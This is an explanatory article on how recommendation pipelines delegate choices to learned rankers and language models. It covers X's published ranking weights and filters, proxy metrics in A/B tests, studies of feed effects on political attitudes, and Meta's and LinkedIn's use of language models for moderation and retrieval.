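# Autonomy and oversight of machine-learning and language-model components in recommendation systems

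## What a recommendation system decides, and what it means to delegate the decision

A recommendation system is software that picks items, such as videos, songs, products, job advertisements or friends' posts, from a large collection and shows them to a person in some order. Many of these systems use one person's behaviour to help predict what another will like, because people who liked the same things in the past will probably do so again. YouTube, for example, describes a system that ranks videos for each viewer by device, time of day and past habits.

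Large platforms use a recommendation pipeline, a series of steps that finds candidate items, scores them, filters them and shows a person an ordered selection. Many of these steps are now learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. The example throughout is a video feed. A viewer opens a short-video app on a phone, and the app has to fill the screen.

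### One request, from the collection to the screen

No platform can run its best model over billions of videos each time someone opens the app, so a method that needs less compute first discards nearly all of them. This step is called candidate retrieval. *RADAR* (2025) reports that on video platforms, retrieval typically supplies about a thousand videos, a second model trims them to the low hundreds, and a heavier model ranks the shortlist. *Connected Content Retriever* (2026) reports that retrieval at LinkedIn first narrows billions of documents to tens of thousands, and that the whole retrieval stage has about 120 milliseconds to run.

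Retrieval decides which videos are excluded. A video dropped at this step can't be recommended, however highly the later models would have rated it. Companies steer retrieval with quotas. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a system that keeps several retrieval routes with different objectives and gives each a fixed share of the candidate pool. A 20% quota for new creators (an invented figure) would be a policy about who gets seen, even though it is set in a configuration file.

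The ranker is the model that scores candidate items for one person, which determines their order. It estimates whether the viewer would finish, like or swipe away each remaining video, and a formula combines these estimates into a single score. Filters, which may run at several points in the chain, remove videos that the viewer has blocked or already seen and those that the platform's rules or the law forbid.

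A recommendation system may not show the highest-scoring item first. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes a final re-ranking step that brings in business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetization, so the best-scoring video can be moved down to make room for an advertisement or to avoid showing five cooking clips in a row. How much the order matters depends on the display. Viewers still choose what to watch from a homepage with twenty thumbnails, but when the top video plays automatically, they can only stay or swipe.

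Afterwards the system records what happened, and someone also has to choose what it records. At Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform, the ranker scores hundreds of candidates per request, and recording every candidate that wasn't shown is infeasible. The design in *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) keeps the 200 highest-scoring candidates per session, partly to save storage and partly because the ranker's predictions are more reliable among high scores. This choice is sensible, but low-scoring candidates are missing from that store, so an engineer who later suspects that the scores were wrong has less to check them against.

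The logs become data for the next round of training. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with 400 million daily users, produces tens of billions of training records a day, according to *MISS* (2025). Each new model therefore learns largely from users' reactions to what earlier models selected.

The boundaries between the steps are not fixed. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) combines retrieval, pre-ranking and final ranking in one neural network, which would leave engineers fewer places to inspect intermediate results or insert a rule.

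### The choice, the criterion and the procedure

A company that runs such a feed can delegate the single choice, the criterion behind it, or the procedure for changing the criterion.

At any moment, a video recommendation system decides which video to show a particular viewer first. Companies with large feeds leave this decision to software because no employee could make it in a fraction of a second and then again at the next swipe.

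The criterion is what counts as a good video. Suppose a ranker must choose between a prank clip and a lesson in baking bread. It predicts an 80% chance that the viewer will finish the prank and a 30% chance that she would rate it highly in a survey, compared with 50% and 70% for the lesson. If finishing has a weight of 0.7 and the survey rating 0.3, the prank scores 0.65 and the lesson 0.56, so the prank plays. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the same predictions give the prank 0.50 and the lesson 0.62, so the lesson plays.

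Stated goals do not determine those weights. YouTube's two stated goals are to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize long-term satisfaction. The signals it lists include likes, dislikes, "not interested" clicks and satisfaction surveys, and something has to determine how much each one counts. Kuaishou used to do this with a hand-made formula. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025) describes how the company replaced the formula with a model that learns how to combine the signals, with a gain of 1.39% in time spent in the app. Engineers still designed the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, so the company delegated only part of the criterion.

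The procedure specifies who may change the weight on finished videos from 0.7 to 0.4, and on what evidence. The evidence is usually an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get a changed system and are compared with the rest, who keep the current version, called the baseline.

Ideally, the test would show an effect on the north-star metric, the slower measurement, such as long-term satisfaction or retention, that the company says it wants to improve. Often it cannot, because the effect is too small. Chou (2026) writes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, from experience at Netflix, that most changes to recommendation algorithms affect retention so little that only very large experiments detect the difference. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) quantifies the problem for one company's archive of experiments, where the north star was a measure of profit. Only about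 a tenth of the variation in measured effects on that metric reflected true differences between experiments, compared with about three quarters for the median alternative metric.

Experimenters therefore rely on a proxy metric, a quick measurement that stands in for the north star, the goal that matters. A video feed might use minutes watched. Chou proposes basing the decision on a weighted average, aP + (1 − a)Y, where P is the estimated effect on the proxy, Y is the estimated effect on the north star, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight a should be larger when the proxy is better, and it shrinks towards zero as the experiment grows, so the decision depends increasingly on Y.

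A guardrail metric must not get worse by more than a set margin, however much the main metric improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) gives an example from Spotify, the audio streaming company: a change meant to increase the minutes of music played must not reduce the minutes of podcasts played by too much. The test only has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin, not that there is no loss, and someone has to choose the margin. Spotify's rule also includes checks for deterioration, for instance in the share of users whose app crashes, and for faults in the experiment itself.

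Launch review is the internal decision on whether a tested change goes to all users. Google says that engineers and search analysts review the data for changes to its search engine together with legal and privacy experts. It counted 4,781 launches in 2023, about thirteen a day.

Companies also revise the metrics they use to judge changes. Netflix staff replayed 123 past tests under several launch rules and then adopted a new proxy metric, which the company had computed for 257 tests by the time of *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). People made that change, but agents now do some of this kind of work. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out several steps with software tools, without a person directing each step. A language model is trained on text and can interpret, label and write text and follow instructions in ordinary language. *AgentX* (2026)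 describes agents that search for improvements to industrial recommenders.

### Discretion

Goals, weights and margins leave a component considerable discretion, which is room to choose among outcomes that its instructions all permit. The idea comes from the study of officials. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) examines American police officers, teachers and welfare workers, who work under long rulebooks but still decide who gets what. A police officer cannot arrest everyone who breaks a law during a shift, so the officer has to choose whom to arrest. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion, because officials can apply only part of a rulebook that is too long or contradicts itself. Lipsky argues that officials' individual decisions together become the agency's policy.

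*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed decision-making in Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants had once judged each applicant in person, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s the officials were pressing a button to accept the computer's decision, and later they no longer handled ordinary cases. Their discretion passed to the system designers, who had to define vague terms and turn statutes into decision trees. A court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on travel expenses. A later review, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), adds data analysts to those who gained discretion. It also cites Dutch research in which lower-level staff had kept some freedom of interpretation, though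 it was less visible than before.

The parallel with a video feed is only partial. The Dutch systems ran on if/then rules, and Bovens and Zouridis observe that law in this form is much easier to automate than law that merely lists the interests an official must weigh. An instruction to maximize long-term satisfaction requires this kind of weighing. A feed's designers choose the data, a training target and some limits, and training determines how the weighing is done. Part of the discretion therefore ends up, unwritten, in the learned component.

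Language models provide some evidence of this. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the principles for a good answer conflict or don't settle the matter, so whoever labels the answers must put one principle above another. The priorities of widely used models differed markedly from those of human labellers. The data come from chatbot answers and don't show whether rankers drift from their designers' priorities in the same way, but rankers have similar room to do so.

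### Small choices, repeated

Playing a prank clip before a bread lesson does little harm, but such choices matter because the system makes them so often. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) describes a short-video platform with billions of active users, and small changes add up even across Kuaishou's 400 million. Assuming each Kuaishou user spent an hour a day in the app, a 1.39% gain would add 50 seconds per person, or roughly 5.6 million hours a day in all.

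The number of choices alone proves little, because random errors across billions of them would largely cancel out on average. A bias in the criterion does not cancel, because one model applies it to every user from launch, whereas a thousand officials would make different errors. Buyl and colleagues draw a similar contrast with courts, where precedent builds up case by case and leaves time for correction. In a feed, the bias also enters the logs used to train the next model.

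None of this establishes that a particular feed does harm, and the extra 50 seconds may be well spent. But an effect too small to trouble one viewer may also be too small for an ordinary A/B test to detect, so the company may not find out whether its feed is harmful.

### Autonomy, authority and the duty to answer

Autonomy is how far a component acts without a person's approval. Authority is what a component is permitted to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A ranker that orders every feed unsupervised has full autonomy over each ordering but may have no authority to change the weights. An agent that holds the password to the configuration file is able to change the weights, whether or not anyone has permitted it to. People have long been able to do things they were not permitted to do. Lipsky describes doctors in American veterans' hospitals who were not supposed to treat outpatients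 but apparently did so by listing them as awaiting admission.

*Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "autonomy" in another sense, to classify recommender designs by capability. Its scale runs from passive rankers at level 0 to coordinated groups of agents at level 5, and the level rises with planning, memory, flexible interaction and adaptation. Even a level-0 ranker can select what appears on millions of screens without anyone approving any of the items.

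Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain and justify a decision to a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person or organisation may face consequences. This definition draws on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007).

Transparency alone does not meet this test. A help page that lists ranking signals informs the public but gives them no way to question the company and judge its answer. Launch review comes closer, because the engineers behind a change have to justify it to colleagues who can refuse it, and Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences. But launch review mostly assesses changes before release, and accountability in his sense concerns what someone has already done. The ranker cannot be the actor, so a person or a company has to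 answer for its choices. This does not settle which of them is legally responsible.

Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, prevent, correct or stop what a system does. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s remained formally responsible for every application, but by this definition they had little oversight of any. A video feed selects videos too quickly for a person even to press a button for each one. To oversee it, people instead have to control its weights and quotas and what its filters remove, decide whether to launch it, and be able to restore the previous version.

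## How trained rankers replace written rules

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major platform to have published substantial parts of its ranking code, so its code is the best public evidence of how far a trained ranker has replaced written rules. The code assembles the "For You" feed, the app's default timeline. X released part of it in 2023 and a rebuilt system in several instalments during 2026. Both versions rank posts with a trained model, but they differ mainly in the inputs engineers prepare for it.

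### From features to a record of actions

A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that an engineer has chosen as an input to the ranker, such as the age of a post or the number of times a viewer liked its author's posts last month. The 2023 ranker, a neural network with about 48 million parameters, used thousands of features describing past engagement, content similarity and recency. Training determined how much each feature mattered, but people had chosen each one based on a guess about what makes a post worth showing.

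The weights that combined this network's predictions into a score were partly public. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online reconstruction, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted 27 times as much as an equally probable like. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists key parameters, feature sets and data among the things not released. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file of weights once since releasing it.

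X (2026) says in the README, the document that introduces the code, that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the 2026 system. The system instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from Grok-1, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The transformer takes in a record of what the viewer has liked, replied to and shared. From training on many such records, it learns which patterns come before which actions, so engineers don't have to decide, for example, whether last week's likes matter more than last year's.

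The link to Grok is easy to misread. According to *x-algo*, a teardown of the May 2026 code, the ranker works from coded identifiers of posts, authors and users, and does not take in the text of a post. It can learn that people who replied to these twenty posts tend to reply to that one, without any representation of what the posts are about. (X does use language models to label posts elsewhere in the pipeline.)

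Other companies may not have gone this far. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes a Facebook feed that makes its predictions from thousands of signals, some of which users supply directly by liking a post or joining a group.

### How a post gets its score

Candidate posts come from two main sources. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the viewer follows. A model called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. One half of its retrieval network turns the viewer's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns each post into one. The system then picks the posts whose embeddings best match the viewer's.

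The match is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nobody defines what the numbers in the lists stand for. Suppose each list has only two numbers and the viewer's embedding is (0.9, 0.1). A post about cameras at (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75, while a post about football at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. Scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 reach the viewer. The extra 15 allow for posts that safety checks will remove after ranking.

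Phoenix also does the ranking. For each post in the pool it estimates the probability of many separate actions by this particular viewer, including unwelcome ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Positive weights push a post up and negative weights push it down.

The transformer scores many posts in one pass. Attention normally lets each element of a transformer's input influence how the model processes the others, but on X, as codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* explains, each candidate post can attend to the viewer's context and to itself but not to other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score whatever else is in the batch. This property, called candidate isolation, makes scores reusable. The August code can store up to 750 scored posts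 for three minutes, so someone who refreshes quickly may get a feed from the same pool.

A ranker that scores each post alone cannot take into account that its eight highest-scoring posts all come from one prolific author. X has to add any variety after the ranker has finished.

### Two posts and one weight

Suppose the pool contains a post taunting a politician and a thread of photographs taken with a restored camera. The weights are 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −10 for a click on "not interested". All figures in this example are invented.

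| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt | 4% | 6% | 2% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Camera thread | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With a reply weight of 10, the taunt gets 0.04 for likes and 0.60 for replies and loses 0.20 for "not interested", so it ranks first. Halving the reply weight lowers the taunt's score by 0.30 and the camera thread's by only 0.10, which puts the camera thread first. The two posts switch places at a reply weight of 7.75. An engineer could get the same result by keeping the reply weight at 10 and doubling the "not interested" penalty, which gives the taunt 0.24 and the camera thread 0.30.

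X published its real weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a copied link. The negative weights are much larger in magnitude, at −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report.

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has collected. Readers soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added an explanation to the code the next day. X says the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth that of a like, so a report needs a very large weight to affect the score. If a post has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 and the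 report subtracts about 0.012.

This also makes the published weights hard to interpret. Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rarely people do it, and an outsider cannot separate the two. The reply weight fell from 27 times the like weight in 2023 to ten times now, but a different model now produces the probabilities, so the drop does not prove that replies count for less.

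People still choose which actions the model predicts, as well as the weights. The January 2026 code had 15 predictions and the August code about 60. An action missing from the list can't affect the score, however much it matters to the viewer. A predicted action also has no effect on the score if its weight is zero. The August model predicts whether someone will pause on a post at all, but gives that prediction a weight of zero, whereas each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004.

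Developers also choose which data to train on. According to Antipov, comments in X's code indicate that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. If members of a group chat share a link to a post and all report it, their reports should therefore not count as much. This is a sensible defence against organised campaigns, but it also determines whose objections the ranker learns from. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports might still have effects through moderation or other systems outside the ranking formula.

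### The rules that remain

X's statement about hand-engineered features is largely consistent with the published architecture if it means only that engineers no longer give the ranker a list of relevance features. It is not true of the feed as a whole, but the README's design notes limit it to "content relevance", and the phrase "most heuristics" implies that some remain. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* points out an odd step in the Phoenix feed path, which someone must have chosen to include, that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score.

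Many written rules apply before and after the ranker. The May README lists ten filters that run before scoring, including ones that drop duplicates, old posts and posts with muted words. Two more run after selection, and one of them removes spam and gore.

After the weighted sum, the August code makes several further adjustments:

- **Repeated authors.** The first post by an author keeps its full score, and the *k*th additional one gets a multiplier of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*. The second post therefore keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%.
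- **Strangers.** Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- **Small accounts.** One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can rise to around the 15th or 16th place.
- **Similarity.** A final step trades some score for variety, with a setting of 0.65 on a scale where 1 would mean that only the score matters.

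These numbers can matter as much as the weights. If the taunt in the example came from a stranger and the camera thread from someone the viewer follows, the 75% multiplier would cut the taunt's score from 0.44 to 0.33. The camera thread, at 0.35, would then rank first even with the original reply weight.

The rules on visibility also depend on whom the viewer follows. A stranger's post has to pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from accounts the viewer follows. One is a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The reasoning is that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm than hiding something the viewer asked for. X also has a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the statute quoted in a comment above the code. The system may also reorder ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside suitable ones.

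In July 2026, X added a rule favouring posts by "mutuals", people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026) suggested in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the change should not have been necessary. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the team had noticed that "this data was missing from the algo". Ammon News (2026) reported in *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* that friends appeared less often in people's replies and that the reply section felt like a battleground. X's release notes from May had already listed mutual-follow scores among the data that the system fetches for each candidate, but the ranking may not have used them.

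The fix was a rule that raises the weight on the predicted reply from 5 to 20 when a post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other. If the model gives such a post a 5% chance of a reply, the reply term in its score grows from 0.25 to 1. A post that the viewer is unlikely to answer gains almost nothing, so the rule mainly promotes friends' posts that are likely to start a conversation.

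Training on records of past actions seems to have given friendship less importance than X's own staff thought it should have, and Bier described the symptom as a change in how the site felt. But the separate weights seem to have made the problem easy to fix, because with a single relevance score X would have had to retrain the model or add a cruder bonus.

### What X has published and what it still withholds

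"Weights" can mean two things here. The score weights are the few dozen numbers in the formula. The model's parameters are the far more numerous values inside the transformer that are adjusted during training, and they determine the predictions.

Musk promised in January 2026 to publish the new code within a week and then update it every four weeks. The first release, on 20 January, included the architecture but not the score weights, the training data or a trained model, according to PPC Land (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it a "redacted" version in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He worried that such a release makes people think they could use it for auditing. In May, X added a small trained model with two layers, enough to run the pipeline end to end.

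The August release included the score weights, the filters and the code that trains Phoenix, with synthetic data for experiments, and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says people can run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

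X's users cannot run the ranker that chooses their feed. *What's missing* lists gaps including Phoenix's live parameters, the code that builds each person's action history, and the advertising auction. It also lists several cutoffs for how severe a violation must be, which X has replaced with the dummy value 9.99. X also withheld the prompts that instruct its language models, an omission onyxdigital discusses in *excluded to reduce gameability*. Reducing gameability is a somewhat persuasive reason to withhold the prompts, since spammers would read them too.

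The written rules are now fairly open, so an outsider can calculate exactly what happens to a post with given predictions, but can't calculate the predictions for a real viewer because the trained part of the system remains closed. Publishing the code also doesn't show that the live system runs it. Musk said in July that X would invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

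The published numbers may already be out of date. In October Musk announced work on models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that X did not explain when the change would take effect or how much weight reading would have relative to likes and replies. The effect of better predictions on the feed will depend on that weight.

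### What engagement ranking does to a feed

One argument for learned ranking is that the simple alternatives work poorly. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and shows nothing from accounts the viewer has not already found. Written rules can do better, but they break when people's behaviour changes. A bonus for photographs, for example, makes sense until people attach stock photographs to everything, and then someone has to notice and write an exception. A ranker retrained on recent behaviour can pick up such changes by itself. X also says that dropping manual features made its data pipelines and serving systems considerably simpler. Because the formula includes predictions of negative reactions, viewers can also steer the feed by marking what they don't want. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed this feature in the 2023 version.

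Experiments on the live platform give mixed evidence on whether people like what the ranker selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the first code release. A browser extension collected tweets from each participant's personalised and chronological timelines, and the participants rated them. Among political tweets, 62% of those the ranker chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants slightly preferred the ranker's tweets overall, but not its political ones.

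The same team then reordered the collected tweets by how much each participant said they wanted to see them. This stated-preference ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have strengthened echo chambers, in which people mostly see views from their own side. The team simulated the ranking on tweets that participants had already rated, so nobody used such a feed over time. A real feed would need a way to predict stated preferences for unrated posts.

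An audit of this kind measures what a feed contains. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how a feed affects people. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, which supports the claim about relevance if use is a measure of relevance. Their opinions on some current issues also shifted in a conservative direction. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The switch did not measurably change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

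Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The study persuasively attributes this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led them to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A chronological feed is therefore a less neutral baseline than it seems, because the ranker has already influenced which accounts appear in it. This may help explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes.

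In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how one kind of content was ranked and left the rest of the ranking in place. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign, and for ten days a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. Seeing less of this material warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by about the same amount. The effect was small, although the researchers equate it with roughly three years of average change in these feelings in the United States. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts.

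All three experiments relied on volunteers in one country and predate the 2026 ranker, so their numbers may not hold for the present feed. They also don't establish the cause. The worked example shows how a high reply weight, which the 2023 formula had, could favour hostile posts. But the same pattern could come from the model's predictions, the choice of candidates or a rule applied after scoring. Separating these causes would require changing a single weight for a random group of users and leaving everything else alone. Only X can run that test on its own ranker, since researchers with a browser extension can only reorder the posts that X sends them.

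## Language models that interpret content and users

Some steps in a recommendation pipeline depend on what a post means, although X's ranker does not take the post's text as input. Companies increasingly use language models to interpret posts for these steps. The model receives text and an instruction, and returns output that ordinary software can use, such as a category, a score or an embedding.

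Suppose a woman uploads a video saying that a herbal tea helped her mother's arthritis. A language model receives the transcript and the platform's rule against misleading health claims, and returns the label "misleading health claim" with a confidence of 0.83. The platform's filter removes videos at 0.9 or above, and its ranking formula halves the score of those between 0.7 and 0.9, so the video stays up but few people see it. (The figures are invented.) People wrote the rule and chose the two cut-offs, but the model classed the anecdote as a misleading claim. The later steps receive only the label and the number, so they can't correct a misreading.

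### Describing posts and people

LinkedIn used to rely on several separate systems to find posts from outside a member's connections. According to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025), these included chronological indexes of members' activity, trending posts and collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people liked. In March 2026 the company described how it had rebuilt the feed, which reaches more than 1.3 billion people according to PPC Land (2026). A single retrieval system now finds posts using embeddings that a language model generates from text.

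Most of LinkedIn's records are fields and numbers, so engineers wrote templates that turn them into text. ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users* reports that the text for a post includes its author, engagement counts and wording. The text for a member includes their work history, their skills and an ordered list of the posts they have engaged with. Engineers therefore still choose inputs by hand when they decide what the templates mention, and the language model infers what the resulting text implies.

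One benefit, Net Influencer reports, is that the system can predict a new member's interests from the profile alone, before the member has clicked on anything. In November LinkedIn described another model, Profile Relevance, which Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, likens to a chatbot-style summary of each user, based on their profile and posting history. The system then assesses how well each post fits that summary by topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education.

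Those seven factors leave the model a lot of discretion. For example, an accountant retraining as a nurse may want to read a post about hospital night shifts, though it matches neither her job title nor her industry. Whether she sees it depends on how much weight the model gives one recent post about her nursing course relative to fifteen years of accounting. LinkedIn staff assessed the results by hand, but a reviewer who sees only her profile would probably also conclude that she wants to read about accounting.

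Text is nevertheless a good basis for predicting what people like. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared three ways of representing a person's preferences: a history of the items they had interacted with, a free-form written description, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the description. Predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering when histories were short, and remained competitive as histories grew. The table kept most of the description's predictive value, and simple combinations of all three representations performed best.

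The table is the most useful of these findings for human oversight because a person can read an entry such as "prefers slow films" and object to it, which they can't usefully do with a single number in an embedding. However, the study used descriptions of what people prefer, and a career history is weaker evidence of what someone wants to read.

### Replacing human moderators

Platforms also use language models to enforce their content and advertising rules. According to WYSU (2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wrote that year that these models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas". TechRound reported that the company was also using them to remove apparently harmless posts from the human review queue when the model's confidence was high. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a later test in which language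 models were better than both the existing automation and human reviewers at detecting impersonations of celebrities.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced systems of this kind "over the next few years". According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review by June, and Meta planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The change covers advertisements as well as posts, and human reviewers usually handle appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

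There is a strong case for this change. Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. They are also supposed to cover more languages and handle satire and changing slang better than older classifiers. The human system they replace had such serious faults that even a fairly mediocre model would have been an improvement if it looked at every report. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (November 2025) describes internal documents which estimated that in 2023 users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

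*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's moderation systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. The employees also described "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, and said that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional.

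Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figure is an average. Suppose 80% of decisions concern posts in English, and human reviewers are equally accurate in every language. If the model makes 20% fewer mistakes than they do in English and 15% more in other languages, total mistakes fall by 0.8 × 20% − 0.2 × 15% = 13%. Meta's claim would be true, but people who post in Swahili or Tamil would still be worse off. Error rates for each language would show whether this is happening.

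The figure is also relative. If human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes still gets 8.7% wrong, or 87,000 in a million. Users could judge their chance of losing a post much better from an absolute error rate.

Language models should be more consistent than thousands of contractors, who will not all interpret a rule the same way. But Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may learn the mistakes that reviewers had in common. As Meta replaces reviewers, it will also have fewer new human decisions to train or check the models on, even though slang and scams will keep changing.

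### Vague words and conflicting principles

Accuracy is hard to measure when the rules don't determine the right answer. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. According to an internal presentation that Reuters saw, the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included fake concert tickets and job advertisements from people posing as large technology companies.

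The instructions given to a language model can describe the spirit of a rule. In October 2026 Meta was using a new model trained to find "seemingly benign ad content that is strongly suspected of covertly directing people" to something illegal or harmful, according to MediaPost's *Meta* (2026). An instruction this broad may catch scams and more serious harms that a precise rule would miss. But an advertisement offering a designer handbag at 80% off could be a scam or a clearance sale, and "strongly suspected" does not specify how much suspicion is enough. With wording this broad, the model makes some of the policy decisions that the people who write the rules would otherwise make.

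Precise wording doesn't help when two rules conflict. Suppose someone receives a racist message and posts it to expose the sender. A rule against racist abuse favours removing the post, and a rule protecting discussion of racism favours keeping it.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict in this way and how labellers handle the conflicts. They used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data and the PKU data from Peking University, two public collections of paired answers in which people had marked the better one. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare each pair under 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle, it could choose either answer or neither.

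The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either favored the same answer (though some could be neutral) or favored neither. When the principles agreed, the human choice should have been predictable, but people often chose the other answer, which the researchers call arbitrariness.

The researchers recorded which principle prevailed in each conflict and used the results to rank the principles, much as chess ratings rank players. They could then compare a model's ranking with the human one. A discrepancy of 0% means the two rankings are identical, and 100% means one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated rankings would differ by about 50% on average.

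| Labeller | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on these people's choices | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | under 1% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

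The three off-the-shelf models at the bottom of the table went against a consensus less often than people did, but their priorities differed. In the HH data, people gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. The three models mostly ranked supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views highest. A company that replaced these human labellers with one of these models might get more consistent labels, but it might also change its policy without anyone deciding to.

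GPT-4o's arbitrariness score means little because GPT-4o also supplied the judgements that made up the consensus. Human judgements labelled "arbitrary" may reflect something that none of the 21 principles covers. All three off-the-shelf models date from 2024, so current models may have different priorities.

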